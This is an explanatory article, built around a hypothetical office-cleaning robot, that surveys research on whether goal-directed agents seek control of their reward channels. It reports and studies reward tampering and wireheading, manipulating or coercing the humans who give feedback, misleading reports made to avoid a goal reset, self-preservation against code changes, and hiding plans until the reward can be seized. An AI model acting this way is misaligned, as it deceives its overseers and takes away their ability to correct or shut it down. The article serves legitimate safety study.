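# Whether goal-directed agents seek control over their own inputs and feedback

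## Agents, inputs and feedback

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions that serve some goal. Chess programs and robot vacuum cleaners are both agents. All the information an agent acts on arrives as input, such as sensor readings, files or messages from people. Most agents also depend at some point on feedback, which is any signal of how well the agent is doing, whether it goes to the agent or to the process training it. Examples include the score in a video game and a supervisor's complaint.

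An agent receives inputs and feedback through cameras, cables, code and people, and if it can act on the world, it may be able to act on these too. Researchers have long asked whether goal-directed agents would tend to do so, whatever their goals. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that agents protect how they measure success, and others have built mathematical models in which an agent that maximises reward takes over the equipment that delivers it. The answer matters because people correct AI systems largely through feedback. Choosing a better goal won't remove the problem if nearly every goal gives an agent a reason to control its feedback, but if only some goals and designs do, engineers can try to avoid them.

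### A robot that cleans an office

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrated several kinds of accident with a fictional robot that cleans up messes in an office. Suppose such a robot works on a floor of ten tiles. A camera on the wall films the floor, a program counts the tiles that look clean, and the robot receives that count as its reward. The robot also uses the camera to navigate. An office manager reads the camera's report every evening and can change the robot's settings or switch it off.

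The robot interacts with the office in a loop. At each step it receives an observation (the camera's picture) and takes an action, such as sweeping tile four. One step later it receives a reward and a new observation. The reward function is the rule that assigns a number to each state or outcome, and in this office the counting program carries it out. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, for instance "go to the nearest dirty tile and sweep it, unless the battery is low".

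Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards, usually describes this loop as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP is a model of states, actions and transition probabilities in which an agent collects reward over time. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, so the state has to include everything about the past that affects what happens next. The office example doesn't quite fit this model, because the camera can't see under the desks and the robot has to act on a partial view of the state. An extended version of the MDP covers such cases.

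An agent in an MDP normally maximises a total and not just the next payment. The standard total, as Sutton and Barto set it out in their textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, is

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it, and γ (gamma) is the discount rate, a number from 0 to 1 by which a reward is multiplied for each step of delay. Say the robot has three steps left before the office closes. It can sweep at once, which keeps five tiles clean throughout and earns 5, 5 and 5. Or it can spend the first step fetching a mop, which earns 2, 8 and 8. With γ at 0.9, sweeping is worth 5 + (0.9 × 5) + (0.81 × 5) = 13.55, and fetching the mop is worth 2 + (0.9 × 8) + (0.81 × 8) = 15.68. The mop wins. A lower discount rate reverses the choice:

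| Plan | Rewards | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sweep at once | 5, 5, 5 | 13.55 | 8.75 | 5 |
| Fetch the mop first | 2, 8, 8 | 15.68 | 8.00 | 2 |

The switch comes at a γ of about 0.62. An agent with γ near 1 is far-sighted, and one that gives no weight to reward beyond the present step or episode is myopic. (An episode is one self-contained run of the task, such as a single game or a single evening's cleaning.)

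A final goal is one an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is a means to a final goal. Fetching the mop is instrumental for the robot because it has no value to the robot in itself. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) defines an instrumental goal precisely enough to use in proofs. Under its definition, an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases the reward it receives. Fetching the mop and charging the battery both meet this definition. The rest of this subject is about whether gaining control of the camera does too.

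### Where the reward comes from

On a strict reading of the textbook account, the robot could never take control of its reward. Sutton and Barto place the agent's boundary at the limit of what it can change arbitrarily, so its motors and sensors count as part of the environment. The computation of the reward also counts as part of the environment, since they treat it as beyond the agent's power to change at will because it defines the task.

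That convention is sensible for a board game running inside a computer but odd for an office. Amodei and colleagues point out that something physical, such as a sensor or a set of transistors, has to compute the reward, and that an agent with a wide enough range of actions could in principle reach it. An agent's reward channel is the chain of sensors, code and people through which the reward reaches it. The robot's channel consists of the lens, the cable, the counting program and the manager who can change the settings, all in the same building as the robot.

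Everitt and colleagues therefore distinguish the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designers had in mind, from the observed reward, which is the number the agent actually receives. An ordinary MDP does not make this distinction. When the two rewards can differ, a robot might do several things about the camera and the people behind it, with very different consequences.

### What the robot might do about the report

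A robot that uses a camera to find dirty tiles might keep the lens clean. Dust on the lens would hide some of those tiles and make the robot waste steps on the wrong part of the floor, so wiping it off is worth the effort. Everitt and colleagues show that if a reading can affect reward only through the agent's own later actions, the agent's only reason to influence the reading is to make it more informative. Designers would usually like this, but it has a drawback. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates its user to learn more about the user's preferences.

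Amodei and colleagues imagine their robot disabling its own vision so that it finds no messes, or covering them with material it can't see through. With a camera on the wall, the robot could tape a photograph of ten spotless tiles over the lens. If that takes the whole first step, the rewards are 0, 10 and 10, and at a γ of 0.9 the total is 0 + 9 + 8.1 = 17.1, which is more than the robot would get by mopping, even though the floor stays dirty. This is reward tampering, which means raising the reward received by changing the reward channel instead of doing the intended task. Rewriting the counting program would also be tampering. Everitt and colleagues treat the two separately because the photograph corrupts the input to the reward function, while the rewrite replaces the function itself, and a remedy for one may not fix the other.

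A robot that covers its camera with the photograph can no longer find the charging point, because it steers by that camera. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent has somewhat less reason to tamper when it shares observations with the reward function in this way, and that this effect disappears when the two use different sensors.

A robot that earned a point for each mess it cleaned might tip over a bin so that it could clean up the contents. Everitt and colleagues call this gaming rather than tampering, since the camera and the program would be working correctly and the fault would lie in the rule the designers chose. They also don't count it as tampering when an agent changes what a sensor sees in ordinary ways, such as by turning its head. An agent tampers when it changes the relation between the facts and the sensor's reading by more than the designers intended. Tampering therefore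 can't be identified from the robot's movements alone, because the definition depends on the designers' intentions.

Wireheading is the older name for an agent directly stimulating or setting its own reward. The idea comes from an experiment at McGill University in which rats pressed a lever to send a current into their own brains, reported in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (Olds and Milner, 1954). By Olds's account, the first rat did so about once every five seconds (quoted in Thompson, 1999, *James Olds*). The self-starvation findings date from later experiments, although some retellings, such as Yampolskiy's in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, have the McGill rats giving up food and dying early. Rossi and Stutz (1978), in *The self-deprivation phenomenon*, saw self-starvation in only eight of sixteen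 rats, nearly all of them with the electrode in one bundle of nerve fibres.

Finally, the robot might influence the person who reads the report. In another example from Amodei and colleagues, it might hide when people are around so that they can't tell it about new kinds of mess. It might also persuade the manager that the stain by the door is part of the pattern. Amodei and colleagues warn that when a human helps decide the reward, the agent has an incentive to coerce or harm that person. Yampolskiy likewise lists psychological and physical manipulation of an AI system's owners among the ways the system could raise its reward. Engineers can protect a camera by sealing it in a locked box, but they can't isolate a manager that way. Interference is also harder to define when a person is involved, because a robot that truthfully reports "the stain won't come out" is influencing the manager too,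 in a way the manager wants.

### A clean floor or a report of one

The photograph's usefulness to the robot depends on its final goal, which could concern the world (a clean floor) or the signal (a high count). While the camera works and the robot can't reach the lens, both goals lead to the same actions, so watching the robot sweep won't reveal which goal it has. Using the photograph is the best plan available if the goal is a high count, but if the goal is a clean floor, it is a wasted step that also leaves the robot unable to see what needs cleaning.

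The way reinforcement learning sets up its problem favours goals about signals. Sutton and Barto state a "reward hypothesis", according to which everything we mean by goals can be well thought of as maximising the expected total of a number the agent receives. Taken literally, this means the agent's goal is to receive that number. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau illustrated the consequence in 2011 with a device they named the delusion box. Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) describes it as a function d between the environment and the agent. The environment sends an observation o, the agent receives d(o), and the agent chooses d. An agent that scores its success purely by its observations can then set d to show it whatever scores highest.

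In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hibbard proposes that designers define an AI agent's goal over the agent's model of its environment instead of over its raw observations. He thinks people have goals of this kind, and uses his dogs as an example. He wants the dogs to be well, and he judges how they are from a mental model built from what he sees and hears. A delusion that all was well would spoil the model without helping the dogs, so he has a reason to avoid it. Films don't mislead him because what he sees in them updates his picture of a make-believe world, not his picture of the real one.

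The example is good, but it comes from introspection and doesn't explain how anyone would give a machine such a goal. The designers of the cleaning robot want a clean floor, but they can't feed a clean floor into a training program, so they use a number instead. Amodei and colleagues note that in principle there is always some reward function, written in terms of the agent's actions and observations, that is equivalent to the true objective, but that it often involves such complicated long-term dependencies that it is prohibitively hard to use. In practice the designers reward what the camera shows and hope that the robot learns to aim for a clean floor.

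A robot with a goal about the world can still have a reason to influence its feedback. If its final goal were a clean floor and the manager were about to reset it to polish windows, it would have a reason to prevent the reset, perhaps by giving a misleading report. Only a robot that values the signal has a reason to put the photograph on the lens, but influence over people can be useful to both kinds of robot.

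### Would help, would seek, does seek

People who say that agents "seek control over their inputs" may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

The weakest claim is that control would help the robot, because covering the lens would raise its reward. This depends only on the office and the reward scheme, so anyone can test it by covering the lens and checking the reward, without knowing how the robot makes decisions. Everitt and colleagues define an instrumental goal in this sense, and they say that such goals matter mainly for systems capable enough to make use of them. The claim is false if the reward function already gives the maximum reward in every state, because tampering then gains nothing.

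A stronger claim is that an ideal agent would seek control. An ideal agent works out the consequences of every available policy and follows the best one. "Seek" here means choosing an action because of its effect on the input, and doesn't imply feelings. The claim holds for the robot only if the photograph is better than every alternative, which depends on the final goal, what the robot gives up by tampering, and the discount rate. When γ is 0.5, the photograph is worth 0 + 5 + 2.5 = 7.5 and sweeping is worth 8.75, so an ideal robot would leave the lens alone. Mathematical proofs can settle claims of this kind, given their assumptions.

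No proof about ideal agents can establish the strongest claim, that real trained systems do seek control over their inputs and feedback. Training produces a policy that earned high reward in the situations it met, which may or may not be one that calculates the total reward from each option and picks the largest. A robot that learned its job in an office with the camera bolted to a high ceiling has never earned reward by covering a lens, and it might go on sweeping for years beneath one it could easily reach. Conversely, a robot that once knocked a cloth over the lens by accident, and got a perfect score for it, could come to do so regularly without understanding why it raises the score.

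## Omohundro's argument that agents protect how they measure success

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist whose company Self-Aware Systems worked on self-improving programs, made the best-known early case that an ideal agent would guard its own measure of success. He set it out at length in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (Omohundro, 2007) and again in a conference paper. The conference paper, *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008), concludes that almost all sufficiently advanced systems will protect their utility functions from modification and their "utility measurement systems" from corruption. A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome according to how desirable it is. It resembles a reward function, but nobody has to give the agent the number, because the agent uses it to compare possible futures. Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives",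 meaning that they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them.

### Why a self-improving system would have a utility function

Omohundro wanted a conclusion that holds for neural networks, theorem provers and every other design, so he started from self-improvement. A system that can rewrite itself has a reason to look for what he calls vulnerabilities, which are faults that use up space, time, matter or usable energy with no benefit by the system's own standards. His example in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (Omohundro, 2007) is a bird that mistook its reflection in his car bumper for a rival. It flew at the bumper for hours and came back every day for a month.

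Circular preferences are a vulnerability that any agent could have. Suppose the cleaning robot prefers the kitchen to the lobby, the lobby to the hall, and the hall to the kitchen. It will drive in circles until its battery is flat. Inconsistent beliefs can also cause losses. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and a 60% chance of no rain. It will then consider 60 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and for another that pays $1 if it doesn't. If it buys both, it spends $1.20 and gets back exactly $1. Philosophers call a set of bets like this a Dutch book.

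An agent with none of these vulnerabilities must behave as if it maximised expected utility, which is the average of its utility function over possible outcomes, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. Omohundro adapted this theorem from John von Neumann and later economists. They started from axioms that a rational agent ought to accept, but he thought it hard to argue that a machine with a complicated history would obey any set of axioms. It is easier to argue that breaking them would leave the machine worse off. Evolution removes only the faults that animals run into, so birds might stop attacking bumpers if the world were full of them, but a self-improving system could look for faults that would appear in situations it has never met.

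The theorem covers only behaviour, so it doesn't show that the system contains an explicit utility function. Omohundro argues for that separately in *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a talk from March 2008. Programmers may bury a system's goals deep in its algorithms. But a system that can predict its own future will realise that later versions of itself will also make changes, and that it should state its present goals clearly if those changes are to serve them. For example, if the robot's preference for clean floors is scattered across hundreds of rules about brooms and bins, a later rewrite for speed might delete the rule against sweeping dirt under the rug.

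*AI prediction case study 5* identifies this step, in which AI systems re-express their goals as a utility function, as a key assumption. It also points out that Omohundro counts people who want to improve themselves as evidence for his thesis, so people who don't should count against it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a related point about Dutch books in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012): an agent that expects no clever bookmakers, or never bets, loses little by having incoherent beliefs and may save itself some effort.

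These objections seem right, and they make it doubtful that every advanced system would become a consistent maximiser. But the rest of Omohundro's argument requires only a system that predicts the consequences of its actions and chooses between them by a fairly stable standard.

### Guarding the function and the measurement

*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) calls the utility function the most precious part of a system that chooses by it, because changing the function alters everything the system does afterwards. The running example is a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. The robot would resist being changed to enjoy checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. Omohundro expects systems to copy their utility functions and store the copies securely.

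He also lists exceptions, all of which arise because a utility function is physically stored in the world. If a system's goal were to maximise the time for which its stored utility function equals zero, it could best achieve this by overwriting the function. A system short of memory might delete parts of the function that it never expects to use. The exception he finds most interesting, which he credits to Carl Shulman, is deterrence. An agent might change its utility function to value revenge, even when taking revenge would harm the agent itself, and show this to its rivals so that they leave it alone. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) developed this idea in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, arguing that an advanced system might change its goals to become better at bargaining and cooperating.

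Omohundro later added systems under pressure to the exceptions to the rule that agents keep their goals. A very poor system might agree to promote a marketer's products in return for money, and a defeated military system might accept new goals that keep some of its old ones rather than be destroyed. Similarly, if the manager will scrap the cleaning robot unless it agrees to polish windows on alternate days, a clean floor every other day is better than none. In all these cases the agent uses its present goals to judge whether the change is worthwhile, which is the same reasoning that leads agents to keep their goals in other cases.

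A utility function is of little use to an agent that can't tell which outcome it has brought about, so the agent also needs a working way to measure success. Omohundro worries about what the literature calls counterfeit utility, a high score obtained without the thing the score is supposed to measure. Yampolskiy credits him with examples from human life, including forged money and students who break into school computers to change their grades.

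Something similar happened inside Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat built in the late 1970s to discover new ideas by changing its own rules. Eurisko rated each rule by how often it contributed to a good result. One rule earned a very high rating just by finding highly rated rules and adding itself to the list of rules that had proposed them. Any system that uses such ratings to decide which rules to run has a reason to remove a rule like that, but Eurisko didn't. According to Yampolskiy, Lenat himself dealt with the program's problems by separating the code that computed its rewards from the code it could modify. The episode shows that a measurement can be corrupted from within, but it is not evidence that a system will protect it.

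### Opposite predictions about the same camera

Omohundro's theorem gives an agent some utility function without specifying what the function is about. In his 2008 talk, he imagined that the chess robot has an internal register that counts its wins. If its utility function is to make the register as large as possible, a short program that keeps adding one to the register will do better than any amount of chess. He compares this to the rat pressing its lever. He says the problem doesn't arise if the function is about games won in the world.

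The cleaning robot chooses in the same way between sweeping, mopping and taping a photograph of a spotless floor over the lens. The table compares the plans over three steps with a discount rate of 0.9.

| Plan | Tiles actually clean | Value if the goal is a clean floor | Tiles reported clean | Value if the goal is a high count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sweep at once | 5, 5, 5 | 13.55 | 5, 5, 5 | 13.55 |
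| Fetch the mop first | 2, 8, 8 | 15.68 | 2, 8, 8 | 15.68 |
| Tape up the photograph | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 10, 10 | 17.10 |

The photograph is the best plan for one goal and the worst for the other, although the robot predicts the same events in both cases. The two goals also lead to different behaviour when the camera breaks by itself. Suppose a software fault freezes the picture and leaves the count stuck at ten. A robot that wants a clean floor has a reason to repair the fault because it can no longer see where to sweep, whereas a robot that wants a high count has a reason to leave the fault alone and keep the repairman away. If the count freezes at zero instead, both robots have a reason to fix it. Repairing a camera that reads too low therefore reveals very little about a robot's goal, and a camera that reads too high is a much better test.

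Bostrom cites the standard formula, in which the value of information is the expected value of the best decisions made with it, minus that of the best decisions made without it. Suppose a robot wants a clean floor, and there is a spill on either tile three or tile eight, with equal chances, but it has time to sweep only one. If its camera lens is dusty, it has to guess and cleans half a spill on average, whereas with a clear lens it cleans the whole spill. Wiping the lens is worth half a spill, and the robot should do it if that gain outweighs the effort. If the robot has time to sweep both tiles anyway, a clear lens is worth nothing. So an agent with a goal about the world has a reason to want accurate readings only where they could change what it does.

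Omohundro treats the choice between these goals as a matter of how the utility function is formulated. This makes it sound easier than it is, because the robot's designers can't use the clean floor itself as input to a training program. Yampolskiy concluded that wireheading in highly capable self-improving systems was still an unsolved problem, despite the common opinion that such systems would choose not to do it. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* excludes reinforcement learners whose only goal is reward from its discussion of advanced AI, because they may wirehead, and assumes a future design whose utility function concerns states of affairs.

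The conclusion that agents protect their measurements from corruption therefore holds for agents with goals about the world. An agent whose goal is the reading itself would benefit from what its designers call corruption, as later formal proofs about agents that alter their inputs confirm. A ladder that reaches the camera would still be useful to both versions of the robot. Omohundro's reasoning supports the idea that access to the sensor is useful for many goals, but it doesn't support a single prediction about what an agent would do with that access.

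### Bostrom's restatement

Bostrom gave the general idea its usual name, instrumental convergence. He calls an instrumental value convergent if attaining it would raise the chances of an agent's goal being realised, for a wide range of final goals and situations. He infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue such values, because a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise what would help it. Others have since disputed how wide the range of goals really is.

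He dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that an agent feels and might resist by willpower. He points out that most people have good instrumental reasons to fill out their tax returns, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

Bostrom calls the protection of goals "goal-content integrity." An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them in the future, so it has a reason to prevent changes to them now. This applies only to final goals, since a sensible agent revises its subgoals as it learns. For software that can copy itself, Bostrom considers goal-content integrity even more fundamental than survival. The cleaning robot would lose little that it cares about if the manager replaced it with a better machine that had the same goal. It would lose more if the manager kept it but gave it a new goal, because it would then stop working to keep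 the floor clean.

His exceptions overlap with Omohundro's. Agents may change their goals to save storage or to win the trust of partners who can inspect them. They may also change them because others have preferences about their goals, or because one of their final goals is to be a certain sort of agent, such as a compassionate one.

Bostrom lists five categories of convergent values: self-preservation, goal-content integrity, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources. Control over feedback isn't one of them. Protecting sensors fits best under cognitive enhancement, where he says agents will tend to value many kinds of information. Resisting feedback that would change an agent's goals belongs under goal-content integrity. The difference matters because the most direct philosophical attack on the argument concerns only goal-content integrity.

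### The timing problem

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that a rational agent has no instrumental obligation to keep its goals. They distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. The instrumental convergence thesis relies only on means-rationality, because its defenders want it to apply to agents with any goals, however strange. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) also defines instrumental rationality as adopting suitable means to one's ends.

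On the forum LessWrong, a critic of the paper adapted one of its examples into the case of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and never finish. She doesn't press it, but she does paint that day, as her goal requires. On the second day she doesn't paint, but she no longer has the goal, so she isn't neglecting the means to anything she wants. According to Southan and colleagues, an agent that drops a goal in this way never fails to take a required means to a goal it has.

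An obvious objection is that Marian goes wrong when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall then and can see that it won't get painted unless she keeps wanting it. Southan and colleagues anticipate this and call it the delay objection. They accept that an agent normally shouldn't throw away something it will need later, but they make an exception for the goal itself. Any failure then comes after the agent has dropped the goal, so it never fails at a goal it has at the time. The critic who adapted the example answered that irrationality consists in failing to take the necessary means to a goal, rather than in failing to achieve it, and that Marian fails to take those means on the first day.

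Other participants put the disagreement in terms of how an agent scores the future. Write s₁ for today's state and s₂ for tomorrow's, V₁ for the score that today's goal gives a state, and V₂ for the score given by whatever goal the agent has tomorrow. An agent could maximise either of these totals:

V₁(s₁) + V₁(s₂) + …

V₁(s₁) + V₂(s₂) + …

Suppose the robot can keep eight tiles clean on each of two days, and the manager offers to reset it tonight so that it polishes windows tomorrow. By the first total, keeping its goal scores 8 + 8 = 16 and accepting the reset scores 8 + 0 = 8, so it refuses. The second total scores tomorrow by the new goal, so polishing eight windows would bring the reset's total to 16 as well. But an agent using the second total would favor whichever goal gave it a higher score, and would immediately accept one that scored every state of the office at 1,000. One participant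 found such agents very strange and knew of no satisfactory formal description of an agent indifferent to changes in its goals.

Southan replied that the paper doesn't assume either way of scoring and makes no prediction about what agents will do. He held that keeping a goal is usually instrumentally rational, but that instrumental rationality doesn't forbid dropping one. He also rejected the suggestion that the argument works only for extremely myopic agents. Another participant thought the disagreement was about what "goal" means. This participant argued that if having a goal means having a mechanism that picks actions because they are expected to achieve it, that mechanism will reject dropping the goal. The participant doubted that anything less would be a goal in the ordinary sense.

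The critics have the stronger case for the agents that Omohundro described. An agent that ranks every action by its present utility function will, barring the exceptions, rank dropping that function low, whether or not philosophers would call the alternative irrational. However, Southan and colleagues show that this result assumes the agent scores the future in a particular way, and rationality doesn't guarantee that every agent with a goal will do so. When a critic argued that people will probably build AI systems that judge the future by their present values, Southan found this plausible but noted that the argument is narrower and rests on more assumptions.

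The timing problem applies only to feedback that would change the goal itself, such as a bad report that leads the manager to reset the robot. If Southan and colleagues are right, the robot can let the manager see that report without being instrumentally irrational, even though it could have hidden the report and kept its goal. The argument that agents protect their sensors is unaffected. If a robot wants a clean floor today and will still want one tomorrow, it is irrational for it to let its lens clog up tonight, because tomorrow it will fail at a goal it still has. The same is true of a robot that wants a high count and doesn't put up the photograph.

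## Why a reward maximiser would take over its reward channel

Omohundro's argument doesn't settle how far an agent would go to corrupt its measure of success if the measure itself were its goal. Several formal papers address that question, mostly for agents that maximise reward by definition. They leave open whether training produces such agents.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, worked out which kinds of agent would use their delusion box. In their model, each action has two parts. One part, such as "sweep tile four", goes to an inner environment, which represents the ordinary world. The other is a short program that the box runs on the next observation before the agent receives it. The program initially leaves observations unchanged. Taping up the photograph corresponds to choosing a program that returns an observation of ten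 clean tiles whatever the floor looks like.

Ring and Orseau's agents are versions of AIXI, a mathematical ideal that Marcus Hutter defined. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer could run it, but it helps in working out what an agent with unlimited reasoning would do. Ring and Orseau compare four versions, which differ in what they maximise.

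The reward seeker adds up the rewards, each between 0 and 1, that it expects over a fixed number of future steps. The reward arrives as part of the observation, so the agent can program the box to replace every reward with a 1. It will do this once it is confident enough that the box exists.

To find out how confident it has to be, Ring and Orseau compare a gloomy estimate of using the box with a rosy estimate of leaving it alone. Let P be the probability the agent gives to the box existing, and r its average reward per step without the box. If the agent tries to use the box, it gets 1 per step if the box exists and at worst 0 if it doesn't, so it averages at least P. If it never tries, it gets r if the box exists and at best 1 if it doesn't, so it averages at most Pr + (1 − P). Using the box is therefore certain to be better when

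P > Pr + (1 − P)

which rearranges to

P > 1/(2 − r)

If r is 0.5, the agent uses the box once P is above 1/1.5, or about 0.67. If r is 0.9, the threshold rises to 1/1.1, or about 0.91. An agent that already does well has less to gain from the box, so it needs a higher P before using it.

These figures are upper limits, because both estimates use assumptions unfavourable to the box, such as that the agent loses all its later reward if an attempt fails, which often wouldn't happen. Suppose the robot has 100 steps left, that trying the trick takes one step in which it earns nothing, and that it goes back to sweeping if the trick fails. Trying is then worth 99 × (P + (1 − P)r), and not trying is worth 100r. With r at 0.5 the robot should try if P is above about 0.01, and with r at 0.9 if P is above about 0.09. So a reward maximiser with plenty of time doesn't need to be confident that it can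 tamper with its reward, as long as finding out takes few steps. It does need to have thought of the possibility. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to raise P as high as necessary, but a robot that has never come across its own camera might not have explored enough.

The goal seeker gets a utility of 1, once, for reaching its goal, and this halves with each step of delay. It uses the box too. Ring and Orseau define the goal as a function of the agent's observations only, so the result covers an agent that wants its camera to show ten clean tiles, but not one that wants the tiles themselves to be clean. If the shortest series of observations that would satisfy the goal takes n steps, and producing it without the box takes k steps, the agent uses the box when P is above 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ. For a robot that could show itself a clean floor in one step or sweep the floor in four, this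 threshold is 1/8.

The prediction seeker scores a point whenever it correctly predicts its next input. The real office is hard to predict, so once this agent believes the box exists, it programs the box to produce inputs that are easy to predict, such as endless zeros.

The knowledge seeker wants to rule out as many as it can of the environments it still considers possible. It can't learn anything more about the office from observations it has written itself, so it has a reason to leave the box alone. Ring and Orseau argue this for the optimal knowledge seeker, which plans with full knowledge of its true environment. They claim only that it won't use the box consistently. They expect similar behaviour from a version that has to learn about its environment.

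Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge seeker may be the best design for an artificial general intelligence. That seems a poor recommendation, because a cleaning robot that wanted only to learn would have no interest in keeping the floor clean and might prefer to take it up to see what was underneath. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard objects that knowledge seekers have a very specialised utility function, whereas designers need a remedy that works for many kinds of agent. He also points out that Ring and Orseau's arguments are not complete proofs, and they call their results "statements" rather than theorems. The lack of a complete proof hardly matters for the reward seeker, because the reasoning is so short.

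### When someone can change the agent's code

*One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) compares hacking one's own reward to taking drugs. It guesses that AIXI would probably refrain, since an early death would leave it with little reward in the long run, but refers readers to Ring and Orseau for another view. The comparison fails for Ring and Orseau's reward seeker, which can overwrite the reward without changing the rest of the observation, so it still sees what is going on and reasons as well as before. Their goal seeker and prediction seeker have to replace the observation itself, which blinds them.

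Ring and Orseau then make the agent mortal by placing its code inside the inner environment, where other things can read and alter it. They introduce a fifth agent, the survival agent, whose only goal is to keep its original code. It scores a point at each step if the code is unchanged. They argue that the optimal reward seeker, once it has a delusion box, behaves exactly like the survival agent. It sets its reward to 1 at every step while its code is intact, and the reward drops to 0 if something alters the code, so its rewards match the survival agent's scores.

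The argument assumes that only one other program can replace the agent's code, a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and makes the box report a reward of 0. It also requires the agent's true observations to reach it alongside the false reward. The result applies to an agent that already knows its environment. Ring and Orseau only find it reasonable to expect that a learning agent would end up doing the same.

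Whether the program resists replacement depends mostly on what would replace it. Suppose the manager planned to install new software that would leave the photograph on the lens. The old program would expect the same perfect scores either way, so it would have no reason to resist. The reward seeker protects the false reward, and it protects its own code only when that reward depends on it.

An agent's preference for survival also depends on the scale of its rewards. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, define death as the point after which an agent receives no more observations and takes no more actions, and they prove that AIXI-style agents treat it as a state with a reward of 0 for ever. An agent that knows its environment and never receives a negative reward will avoid certain death if it can get any positive reward by surviving.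 If its rewards are all negative, it will seek death. Suppose a robot receives 0.8 at each of ten steps, and its designers then subtract 1 from every reward. A shift like this normally makes no difference to an agent's choices, because it lowers every option equally, but here it lowers the value of staying alive from 8 to −2 and leaves the value of death at 0. A reward seeker with a delusion box could raise its reward to the new maximum of 0, but dying would give it the same total, so it would have no reason to prefer survival. The survival result therefore holds only if tampering gives more reward than being switched off.

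If tampering would bring more reward, the prospect of it could affect what the agent does long beforehand. An agent that expects to control its reward later has a reason to stay in operation now and to hide its plans. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) compares such an agent to a grizzly bear that performs tricks for fish and then works out where the fish come from. The paper adds that the agent might do its assigned work only to avoid suspicion. If so, years of good work would be little evidence of what it would do once it could reach the reward channel.

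### What rewards can teach an agent about its goal

Ring and Orseau give their agent a reward to maximise and a device for faking it. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, consider an earlier stage, when the agent is still learning what its reward depends on. They argue that the agent can never distinguish the reward from what the reward was meant to indicate. If people send a large reward because something in the world pleases them, the agent may conclude that sending the reward pleased them, and no observation can refute this.

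Cohen explained the argument with a thought experiment in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a podcast interview. Imagine a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera points at the display, a program reads the number in the picture, and the agent receives that number as its reward. The set-up deliberately removes the difficulty of deciding what is good. The agent doesn't know how its actions affect the reward, so it has to form explanations and check them against experience. Two of them fit everything it has seen:

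- The reward equals the number on the box. Cohen calls this the distal model, because the box is far from the agent.
- The reward equals the number the camera sees. He calls this the proximal model.

The explanations predict different rewards only when something comes between the box and the camera. So the agent might hold a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera and see which number it receives. It receives the number on the paper, which disproves the distal model, so from then on it plans with the proximal one.

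The test can have only one result, because every reward reaches the agent through the camera, so no reward can contradict the idea that reward is whatever the camera sees. Telling the agent that some rewards are mistakes doesn't help much. If the designers hold up the paper themselves and press a button that means "ignore this one", the agent can still explain reward as whatever the camera sees when nobody presses the button. Cohen thinks designers might be able to make the proximal explanation so complicated that the agent never considers it, but he presents this as a question for research.

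The agent has correctly learnt what causes its reward. It hasn't concluded that its designers wanted paper in front of the camera, and a capable agent might know that they didn't. The argument works because a reward maximiser has no use for that knowledge except in predicting whether people will interfere.

### From taking the reward to guarding it

In Cohen's account, an agent that covers a camera with a sheet of paper becomes dangerous when it tries to stop anyone from taking the paper away. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* quotes him as saying that the agent always can, and always will, use more energy to build an "ever-more-secure fortress" around its sensors.

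His reasoning is about very small increases in probability. Suppose the agent has a 0.999999 chance of receiving the maximum reward for the next million years, and could raise this to 0.9999999 by building a defence against comets. If it received a reward of 1 each year and would lose all of them in a failure, the defence would be worth 0.9 of one year's reward. An agent with other things to do would probably ignore a gain that small. But this agent already receives the maximum, and nothing in its goal discourages it from using energy, so even a tiny improvement is the best use of any energy it can get. People would want some of the same energy for growing food. In an article that The Decoder republished, Cohen and Hutter conclude that a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learner would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival.

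The interviewer at Hear This Idea asked Cohen why the agent wouldn't just rewrite the memory cell that holds its reward, which sounds much easier than taking over the world. Cohen replied that it would have to do both, because an agent that only set the cell to its maximum would expect somebody to notice and shut it down, perhaps the next day. Once an agent is almost certain of full reward forever, changing its own hardware would be risky and gain it little.

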